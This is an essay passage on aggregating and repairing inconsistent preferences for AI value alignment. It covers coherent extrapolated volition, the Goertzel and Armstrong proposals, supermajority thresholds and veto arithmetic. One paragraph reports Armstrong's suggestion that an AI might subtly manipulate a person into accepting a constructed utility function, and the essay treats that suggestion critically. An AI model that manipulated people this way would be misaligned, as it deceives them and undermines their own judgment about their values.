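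Suppose that the person's preferences among the fifty pains are all equally strong, except for her preference for the itch over the year of torture. Both methods then rank the torture above the itch unless that one preference is more than 48 times as strong as each of the others. With five hundred levels of pain, it would have to be more than 498 times as strong. Dividing the series more finely would therefore make it easier for the other preferences to override her preference about its two ends, although nothing about torture or itching has changed. In practice, preferences between neighboring levels might weaken as the steps became smaller. That would offset some of this effect, but not the part that comes from the many preferences between levels that are far apart.

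### A repair can decide an election

The choice of repair can also affect other people. Suppose Person 2 votes with two people who have consistent preferences. One ranks the options B, C, A and the other C, A, B.

| How we treat Person 2 | His ranking | Majority result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave his cycle alone | None | C, B, A |
| Reverse B over A | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| Reverse C over B | B, A, C | B, C, A |
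| Least squares | A, B, C | A cycle |

If we leave the inconsistent voter's preferences as they are, the group has a consistent ranking with C at the top. The two repairs that reverse as little as possible make C and B the winners, respectively. Repairing his preferences by least squares gives the three voters exactly the rankings that Condorcet described, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Repairing each member's preferences can therefore make the group's preferences inconsistent.

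This can't happen if the group averages the strengths of people's preferences and everyone has compared every pair. Each least-squares score is an average, so the group scores are the same whether we repair each person's preferences before averaging or repair the result afterwards. If we average first, there may be nothing to repair, as with Persons 1 and 2, whose loops cancel. Reversing as little as possible lacks this advantage, since it would have discarded one of Person 2's preferences before we found out that it caused no trouble. When strengths are available, it therefore seems better to aggregate before repairing anything.

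### Goertzel's proposal

Two writers have designed procedures that build coherence into the result instead of relying on extrapolation to produce it. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an alternative to CEV that leaves out most of the extrapolation. He uses "volition" in its ordinary sense of what a person chooses, so if Fred wants to kill Steve, that is Fred's volition. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of anyone who extrapolated his wishes and then told him what he really wanted. To make the point, he rewrote Yudkowsky's example so that Fred decides to marry Susie, and an AI rules this out because Fred hopes one day to be free of lust.

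Goertzel would look for a single set of goals and beliefs that does as well as possible on four criteria.

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that one can state it briefly.
- It is similar, on average, to the goals and beliefs that people actually have.
- The evidence supports its beliefs.

He includes beliefs because the content of a goal often depends on them. The procedure settles conflicts by trading the criteria off against each other. If two popular goals contradict each other, it might drop the one that fewer people share, or replace both with a simpler goal that resembles each. Consistency is only one of the four criteria, so if its weight is low enough, the best set could contain a contradiction.

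Goertzel left open the weights, how to measure each criterion, and how to average. The method of averaging can greatly change the result. Suppose two people want to spend nothing on a new park and a third wants to spend $9 million. The amount with the smallest average distance from their wishes is $0. The amount with the smallest average squared distance is $3 million, and the one that keeps the largest distance as small as possible is $4.5 million. Goertzel considered leaving these choices open an advantage. He expected different groups to argue for different settings, and suspected that CEV would involve just as many choices if anyone described it precisely.

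He also had a practical reason to search for the best set as a whole. In experiments with a reasoning program, he had started with inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time, each time choosing a replacement that fit better with the rest. Sometimes he ended up very far from the original beliefs, although a consistent set was nearby. This might happen if one belief contradicts ten others. Giving up the ten one by one removes a contradiction at every step, even though giving up the one would have removed them all. CEV could have a similar problem if it corrected people step by step.

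Goertzel conceded that because his procedure stays close to what people want now, it would probably inherit more of their bad qualities than CEV would. In a society where 95 per cent of people accept slavery, the criterion of similarity would count heavily in favor of keeping it. He suggested using the goals people have in a reflective mood, not those they have in a rage, but he said that this falls far short of the reflection in CEV. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he later tried to correct readers who he thought were confusing aggregation with averaging, and in 2012 he described the aim as a "conceptual blend" of different values. A blend is perhaps a more appealing aim, but it is harder to say what a procedure for blending would maximize.

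### Armstrong's proposal

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong set out to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a utility function. He chose this form because utility functions are more stable than other kinds of preferences when an agent can modify itself, and easier to transfer between agents or situations. He expected people's preferences to become fixed in the near future anyway, and thought it would be better to choose a stable version deliberately than to let them drift until they settled.

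Armstrong's procedure starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her head between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Each is weighted by how strongly she feels. One could find more by asking her short hypothetical questions, but not questions that need a long explanation, because the explanation might change her mind. This makes the result far less extrapolated than CEV. The procedure would correct preferences that depend on factual mistakes, but Armstrong acknowledged that an evil person would get an evil utility function.

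Her wishes about her own wishes raise or lower the weights of the others. The procedure then combines all the weighted wishes, and Armstrong expected this to produce compromises. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play violent online games. Armstrong would also give less weight to preferences about very unfamiliar situations. An itch lasting 2.4 × 10²³ years would surely qualify, so this is one way to limit the influence of the series of fifty pains.

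His first method for combining partial preferences was to add them up. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* explains why this fails. Suppose someone prefers A to B, A to C, and B to each of C, D and E, all with a weight of 1. Adding these up gives A and B the same score, even though she prefers A to B, because B gets credit for beating three options and A for beating only two. If she also preferred B to a sixth option, B would score higher than A.

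He replaced this with a version of least squares. It chooses scores so that the gap between the two options in each partial preference is close to that preference's weight, minimizing the total misfit. A is now two-thirds of a point above B, B is two-thirds above C, and D and E are one point below B. Armstrong also lets stronger preferences count for more in the total. For Person 2, this puts A $1.75 above B and B $1.75 above C, so the ranking is the same as with ordinary least squares.

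The method fills gaps as well as removing cycles. If a person's preferences divide the options into groups that she has never compared with each other, Armstrong gives every group the same average score. A commenter on his earlier version described someone who wants more social connection in a world where everybody has food and shelter, and who wants a good safety net if she is living in extreme poverty. Because she has never compared the two kinds of world, the method would rate them as equally good on average. Armstrong replied that one would add her preference for not being poor. That solves the problem in this case, but only because the missing preference is obvious.

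Armstrong left the question of how to combine different people's utility functions for later. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, he considered weighting them by intensity and adding them, but noted that many preferences are about how other people behave, such as a wish that they follow a particular religion. In his research agenda, he suggested removing people's wishes to harm others before adding. This would also alter preferences to get a better result, but for a moral reason unrelated to consistency.

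### Is there a consistent person to recover?

Repair is easiest to defend if people have consistent underlying preferences and the inconsistencies are errors. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this view, which they found in much of behavioral economics. They argued that economists who base policy recommendations on what people would choose without their psychological biases are assuming that each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes the biases distort. Removing the distortions is known as preference purification.

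A man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. An economist might say that he has a true preference and that the display sometimes makes him choose against it. To test this, we can imagine someone with the same feelings but perfect attention, self-control and reasoning. He notices that he feels more like eating whichever food he sees first. He has made no mistake about the food or about logic, and it is unclear what reasoning could tell him which feeling to ignore. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden concluded that psychology gives us no reason to expect better reasoning to make a person's preferences independent of context.

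If they are right, Person 2 may have no true scale for the least-squares scores to approximate. The objection matters less for factual mistakes, since there was always a fact about which box held Fred's diamond. But extrapolation has already corrected those mistakes, so a repair would have to deal with the inconsistencies that remain, and the objection matters most for these.

It is also unclear whether a repair should work on preferences or on the reasons behind them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, and questions whether maximizing expected utility is the right standard of rationality. If Person 2 has reasons for his preferences, we might use them to decide which preference to give up. For example, he may prefer C to B only because of something he read and has since forgotten, which no calculation with the numbers 2, 2 and 5 could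 reveal.

A defender of repair can accept most of this and reply that a repair only has to be acceptable to the person and doesn't have to uncover anything. Armstrong took roughly this view. He described his utility function as something one constructs, not discovers, and wanted it to be adequate instead of elegant. People make such repairs themselves when they notice a cycle in their preferences and decide which preference to drop, and we don't usually fault them for not finding their true selves.

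However, people may reject even a reasonable repair. Armstrong pointed out that almost everyone has some tendency to reject values that others impose on them. If an AI told someone what she really preferred, she would probably reject it, even if she would have been happy with the same result had she reached it herself. He suggested involving her in the construction and, more worryingly, that if the result were fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her toward it. A commenter thought that people who found out would rebel even more. And if she were manipulated, her acceptance would no longer be evidence that the repair suits her.

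Even honest acceptance may depend on which ranking a person sees first. In experiments, many people have been willing to revise their choices to fit a rule and equally willing to revise them to fit its opposite. Person 2 might well accept A, C, B if he saw that ranking first, and B, A, C if he saw that one first. In the vote with two other people, the group would then choose C in the first case and B in the second.

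## Should coherence be a requirement the extrapolation must meet?

Repairing a cycle in someone's preferences means choosing a ranking they don't have. An AI could avoid this by acting only on the parts of people's extrapolated preferences that are already coherent, which is how Yudkowsky answered Marcello's objection. It would then need a standard for how much coherence is enough and a way to handle the preferences that fall short.

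### When to act, wait or stop

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed different rules for different situations. When humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open and wait. Suppose people might come to want either a city or a nature reserve on an island. If the AI leaves the island alone, they can still build the city later, whereas a cleared forest may take centuries to grow back. But leaving options open can require action, since the AI might have to stop anyone from building there in the meantime.

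The AI needs more agreement among people's extrapolated preferences to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep humanity out of one, because the first closes off more futures. With a thousand possible futures, choosing one closes off 999 times as many as ruling one out.

Distance, muddle and spread also weaken a wish for something faster than a wish against something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This may not justify making people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He gives no rates, but suppose each step of distance halved the force of a wish for something and reduced the force of a wish against something by a tenth. After five steps, the first would keep about 3 per cent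 of its force and the second about 59 per cent.

If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Yudkowsky wanted an attempt at CEV to "fail visibly and safely" if humanity was too chaotic to extrapolate, since programmers could easily mistake a guess for what humanity wants.

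Yudkowsky suggests it might be enough for the AI to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something, without predicting what each person would want. If each of a million people had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the total would almost certainly be between 79.8 and 80.2 per cent. The spread in each person's answer would nearly vanish in the group, unless everyone's answer depended on the same unpredictable event, such as which of two philosophies became popular first.

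Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demoted his rules about agreement and influence because he worried that they would create too much inertia. If large changes needed near-unanimity, humanity might never replace the programmers' first version of the procedure with a better one. If people had to compromise on everything, that would include whether to stop compromising. He therefore thought that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely. That procedure could still include the rules, but only if they didn't get in the way of improving it. He did not say how strong the win would have to be, although rewriting the procedure is probably the most important thing extrapolated people could do with it.

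### Trying again

Arbital has a simpler version of these rules. The AI should ignore any question on which people's extrapolated preferences don't cohere. For example, it should stop people from being turned into paperclips, since they agree about that, but it shouldn't interfere with their pizza toppings. If nothing coheres, not even the wish to avoid becoming paperclips, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should rethink it.

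On this view, the pizza eater's cycle does little to stop an AI from helping them. The AI could offer all three toppings at once and see which one they take, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. It could also work out what they would ask for after learning about their cycle, and use one of the other methods if the answer depended on how someone explained the cycle.

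Rethinking the method is also risky. Arbital warns that if a project went through a dozen definitions of CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. If each flawed definition had a 10 per cent chance of looking fine, the chance of at least one passing would be 72 per cent with twelve definitions and 27 per cent with three. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that programmers who rejected the first result should get about three tries in all.

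Arbital also describes a series of fallbacks for a different kind of failure: the possibility that 90 per cent of extrapolated people would be selfish enough to approve of a world where they could own artificial people as slaves.

1. Extrapolate everyone alive and find what their preferences agree on.
2. Let the extrapolated preferences of those who contributed to the project accept or reject the result as a whole.
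3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. Let the contributors' extrapolated preferences accept or reject this second result.
5. If they reject that too, shut down safely.

The slave owners' preferences could be perfectly coherent, both within each person and across the group, so a coherence requirement would not exclude them. The contributors' veto is supposed to reject bad results that meet this requirement, but the contributors' extrapolated preferences would have to be coherent enough to determine a yes or a no.

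### Reasons that everyone must share

Michael Smith, who held that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want, also made agreement a requirement. His claim was about normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favor of an action whether or not they motivate anyone. On his view, to say that there is a reason to keep a promise is to say that all fully rational people would want someone in that situation to keep it. If some of them would want this and others wouldn't, nobody would have a reason to keep the promise, not even people whose fully rational selves would want it kept. If fully rational people agreed on nothing, there would be no normative reasons.

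This sounds less plausible for matters of taste, but Smith could treat a person's tastes as part of her situation. Fully rational people who disagree about onions can agree that someone who loves onions has a reason to order them. They need to converge on what anyone with her tastes should do in her situation, but their own tastes can differ.

Smith also required internal coherence, because he thought being fully rational includes adjusting one's desires until they form a more unified and better justified set. He was hopeful that people who did this would converge. Moral disputes over slavery and women's rights had once seemed as intractable as those of his own time, but moral argument had helped to settle them in many places.

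Smith's requirement is stricter than CEV's, which allows some dissent. Someone with her hand on a hot stove surely has a reason to move it, even if one fully informed eccentric would want people in her position to leave it there. Smith could reply that the eccentric can't be fully rational. But if we call people irrational because they disagree, convergence becomes true by definition, and we can no longer test whether it would happen.

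Failure also has different consequences for CEV and for Smith's theory. If people's extrapolated preferences don't cohere, CEV gives us nothing to act on, and we need another plan. But if Smith is right about reasons and wrong about convergence, there is no normative reason to prefer one plan to another.

### How much agreement rules out cycles?

An AI that acts on less than unanimous agreement has to make sure that the group preferences it relies on don't form a cycle. Suppose everyone has a consistent ranking of k options, and the group counts as preferring one option to another only if a large enough share of its members do. A cycle through all k options contains k preferences. A consistent person can hold at most k − 1 of them, so the average support for these preferences is at most (k − 1)/k. If the required share is higher than that, the cycle is impossible. Shorter cycles are impossible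 too, because the limit is lower for fewer options.

This is why a group needs more than two-thirds agreement for three options and more than 95 per cent for twenty. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved a closely related result about unbeaten options. An option is unbeaten if no majority of the required size prefers another option to it. With k options, every possible set of rankings has an unbeaten option if and only if the required majority is above (k − 1)/k. With Condorcet's three voters, exactly two-thirds is not enough, because each option loses to another by two votes to one.

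The threshold is set for the worst possible set of rankings, so a lower one might be enough for a particular group. *Consistency in (Super-)Majority Decision* (Xefteris 2011) examines which groups this is true of. The method first cancels each ranking against its exact reverse. Whether the required majority then gives a transitive result depends on how evenly balanced the remaining rankings are. An AI could check this once it had extrapolated everyone's preferences, but programmers who had to set the threshold beforehand could not.

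With thousands of options, the threshold is close to 100 per cent. Greenberg found a lower threshold for options that vary continuously along m dimensions, such as the level of a tax and the size of a park. It applies if people's preferences are continuous and convex, which means roughly that if someone likes two options at least as much as a third, she also likes anything between the two at least as much. An unbeaten option then always exists if the required majority is above m/(m + 1). With one dimension, such as the temperature of porridge, a bare majority is enough, however many temperatures there are, but ten dimensions require about 91 per cent agreement and a hundred require about 99 per cent. *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura's to Greenberg's theorems* gives a common explanation for Greenberg's theorem and the guarantee that comes from single-peaked preferences. Convexity also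 excludes some ordinary tastes. For example, someone who would happily live in a city or a wilderness but hates suburbs does not have convex preferences about how densely to build.

These results assume that each person is consistent. We can extend the count to people with cyclic preferences, although this is our own arithmetic and not part of Greenberg's theorem. Suppose a share c of the group has cyclic preferences and, in the worst case, they all have the same cycle through the k options. Each of them supports all k preferences in it, and everyone else supports at most k − 1. The average support is then at most

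(ck + (1 − c)(k − 1))/k = 1 − (1 − c)/k

and each group preference needs more support than this.

| Number of options | Nobody has the cycle | 10% have it | 25% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 70% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| 20 | 95% | 95.5% | 96.25% |

A few inconsistent people therefore make little difference. Of May's 62 students, 17 had the same cycle, which would put the threshold for three potential marriage partners at about 76 per cent. If everyone had the cycle, the threshold would be 100 per cent, and even unanimous support would not be enough because support must exceed the threshold.

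Yudkowsky's idea of giving muddled preferences less weight would help. If 10 per cent of people had the cycle and each of them counted half as much as everyone else, the threshold for three options would fall from 70 to 68.4 per cent of the total weight. Gaps in people's preferences don't raise the threshold, because someone with no preference between two options supports neither side, but they do make it harder to reach.

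Even without cycles, acting on agreement can lead to an outcome that most people dislike. Suppose a group requires more than two-thirds support for any change, and its members rank three options as follows.

| Share of the group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 30% | C | A | B |

If the group starts with C, 70 per cent want to move to B. Once there, 70 per cent want to move to A. Then 60 per cent would rather go back to C, but that isn't enough for another move, so the group stays with A. Although each move had strong support, most people are worse off by their own standards than when they started.

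Requiring more support for each step prevents this on short paths. If each of two steps has 75 per cent support, at most 25 per cent of people can object to each, so at least half must prefer the end to the beginning. With ten steps, each would need 95 per cent support to guarantee the same result. The AI could also compare each new option with the starting point as well as with the last step, but this would give the starting point more influence over the result.

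### How often would people agree enough?

A simple case shows how restrictive the requirement is under unanimity. If n people rank the options at random and independently, the chance that they all have the same preference between two given options is 2¹⁻ⁿ, because each person after the first has an even chance of matching the first. That is 1 in 4 for three people, 1 in 512 for ten, and about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred.

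A lower threshold doesn't help much if preferences are random. Among a hundred people, the chance that at least 67 would rank a given pair the same way is less than 1 in 1,000. In very large groups, the split would nearly always be close to even.

When there are many options, the supermajority rule can turn into unanimity anyway. With five people and five options, a change needs more than 80 per cent support, which means all five people, so anyone can block it. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) proves that a similar problem affects any rule that never produces a cycle, works for every combination of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and settles each pair of options separately. If there are more options than people, such a rule must give somebody a veto over at least a certain number of pairs. Humanity has more than eight billion members, but there are surely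 even more possible futures.

Real people share a biology and many experiences, which makes them more likely to agree than if they formed their preferences at random. We don't know how much more likely, but we can see why the amount would vary from question to question. Suppose the strength of people's preference for A over B follows a bell curve. The share of people who prefer A then depends on how large the average preference is compared with the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ.

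| Average preference for A, in standard deviations | Share who prefer A | Most options for which this much support rules out a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 3 |
| 1 | 84% | 6 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 43 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 740 |

Pizza toppings would be near the top of this table, and being turned into paperclips would be far below the bottom. Even so, unanimity would be hard to get. Eight billion people would have an even chance of all agreeing only if each person's chance of dissenting were about 1 in 11.5 billion.

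Extrapolation could shrink the standard deviation by correcting people's beliefs, or increase it by giving them different things to care about. The deliberative polls give little reason to assume it will shrink, because on most of the issues two participants became less likely to share a favorite.

### An empty answer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on LessWrong, argued in 2012 that there may be no answer. People's values refer to things in their picture of the world, and that picture may be wrong. Someone who cares above all about the fate of immortal souls might learn that there are none. Wei Dai saw no guarantee of a principled way to translate her concern into a more accurate picture. The sceptic in the 2024 debate on LessWrong relied on this argument.

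Another LessWrong commenter distinguished two claims about CEV. The stronger is that everyone's extrapolation leads to the same values, and the weaker is that the values people reach have something in common. An AI needs only the weaker claim to be true, but the set of values everyone shares can only shrink as we include more people. One person who shared no values with the rest would leave it empty, which is a good reason not to require unanimity.

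If the answer is empty or nearly empty, the AI leaves things mostly as they are. This favours people who like how things are over people who don't. Suppose 90 per cent of extrapolated people would abolish some practice and the threshold for acting is 95 per cent. The 10 per cent who would keep the practice get their way because it already exists.

Wei Dai also asked what CEV would do if extrapolated people did not agree on whether to protect, persecute or ignore an unpopular minority. One reader of the 2004 essay replied that without agreement the AI would not act to protect the minority, though something else it did might protect them as a side effect. The reader also suspected that extrapolation would create enough agreement to avoid the problem. Yudkowsky's lower standard for preventing things might also help the minority. But if the persecution had already begun, it is unclear whether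 stopping it would count as prevention or as steering people toward a new way of life.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a similar problem with a test that Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed for AI systems that can change what people want. A policy passes if it is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every set of preferences under consideration. Inaction always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the test to recommend it in many real situations. With enough different standards, almost any useful action will look worse than inaction by at least one of them.

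The default need not be inaction, but other defaults can be more dangerous. Arbital mentions a parliamentary model, originally from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which representatives of different views negotiate, and one of them becomes dictator at random if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants a terrible future. Suppose 99 per cent of people want a heaven worth 1 to each of them, 1 per cent want to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, and an empty future is worth 0. For the majority, the random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The majority would rather give up the entire future than take that risk, so the 1 per cent can demand that they do. If the default were to change nothing, the 1 per cent could at most block the majority's heaven.

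Defenders of CEV can reply that the AI doesn't need much agreement to be useful, because people with very different ideals can recognize the same disasters. A Marxist and a libertarian would both want to prevent a plague. The AI could prevent such disasters and leave people to argue about their other disagreements. Yudkowsky thought CEV might at least provide "emergency first aid".

This works as long as at least one future survives the vetoes. Suppose any 10 per cent of people can rule out a future, and ten equal groups each object to a different tenth of the possible futures. Together they rule out every future, including the one in which the AI does nothing. In general, if each person objects to at most a share f of the futures, then at least one future has objections from no more than a share f of the people, because the average across futures can't be higher than f. A veto is therefore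 safe, meaning some future will survive, if it requires more than a share f of the people. If people objected only to catastrophes, and these were a small share of the possible futures, a safe veto could require very few people. But if Carlsmith's pessimism is right, and most people's ideal worlds would be nearly worthless to everyone else, each person might object to almost every future. A safe veto would then require almost everyone to agree, unless people mostly objected to the same futures.

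### Coherence as a limit on change

An AI could also apply a coherence requirement while people's preferences are changing, instead of waiting for the result. Kanwal and Tran propose this for AI systems that people use over long periods. They argue that such systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should place limits on how the systems do this, including a requirement of inner coherence.

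Kanwal and Tran divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. Inner coherence means these layers support each other. In their example, a person seeks a higher income to support her family, but the extra work undermines her commitment to them. An AI could help by encouraging her to change the practical goal so that it serves the commitment again.

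To make this precise, they let Dₜ stand for how much the layers disagree at time t. One way to measure it is to count the pairs of options that different layers rank differently. An AI's way of acting is permissible only if

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

where γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflicts less weight, and ε is the total amount of conflict allowed. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 6, a conflict of size 5 that lasted one week would be acceptable. A conflict of size 1 that lasted ten weeks would add up to 6.5 and would not be.

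This kind of coherence differs from having no cycles. If the pizza eater's wants, goals, commitments and values all formed the same cycle, the total disagreement between layers would be zero. If three layers instead had the three rankings in Condorcet's example, each layer would be consistent, but any two would disagree about two of the three pairs. The requirement would therefore rule out cycles that come from conflicts between layers, but not cycles that the layers share.

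A person can also become more coherent by changing the wrong layer. The overworked parent could remove the conflict by ceasing to care about the family. Kanwal and Tran's other constraints might prevent this. One requires the person to endorse the outcome at the end, but a parent who no longer cared might well endorse it. Another limits how far and how fast the AI can shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Prevention would probably have to depend mostly on this second constraint, and designers would have to choose the baseline. In education, for example, the baseline might be what a human tutor would have done.

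When a person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, Kanwal and Tran want the AI to preserve that person's options instead of committing to a guess. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule about spread, applied to a living person instead of an extrapolated one. Kanwal and Tran don't work out how their constraints would apply to groups, where each person's preferences also affect everyone else's.

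An extrapolation could borrow the idea by rejecting any path that made a person's preferences too incoherent, but this risks favoring simple values over good ones. Suppose 60 per cent of the paths lead a woman to care about many things, and half of those paths leave her with conflicts she can't resolve. The other 40 per cent make her single-minded and free of conflict. If we discard every path that ends in conflict, the single-minded paths rise from 40 per cent of the total to 57 per cent of those that remain. Armstrong 7, who wants to destroy all life and preserve the rocks, would pass easily, while a self torn between justice and mercy might fail because she had kept both. An AI that merely declined to act on her conflict would not have this effect, because she would still count on every other question.
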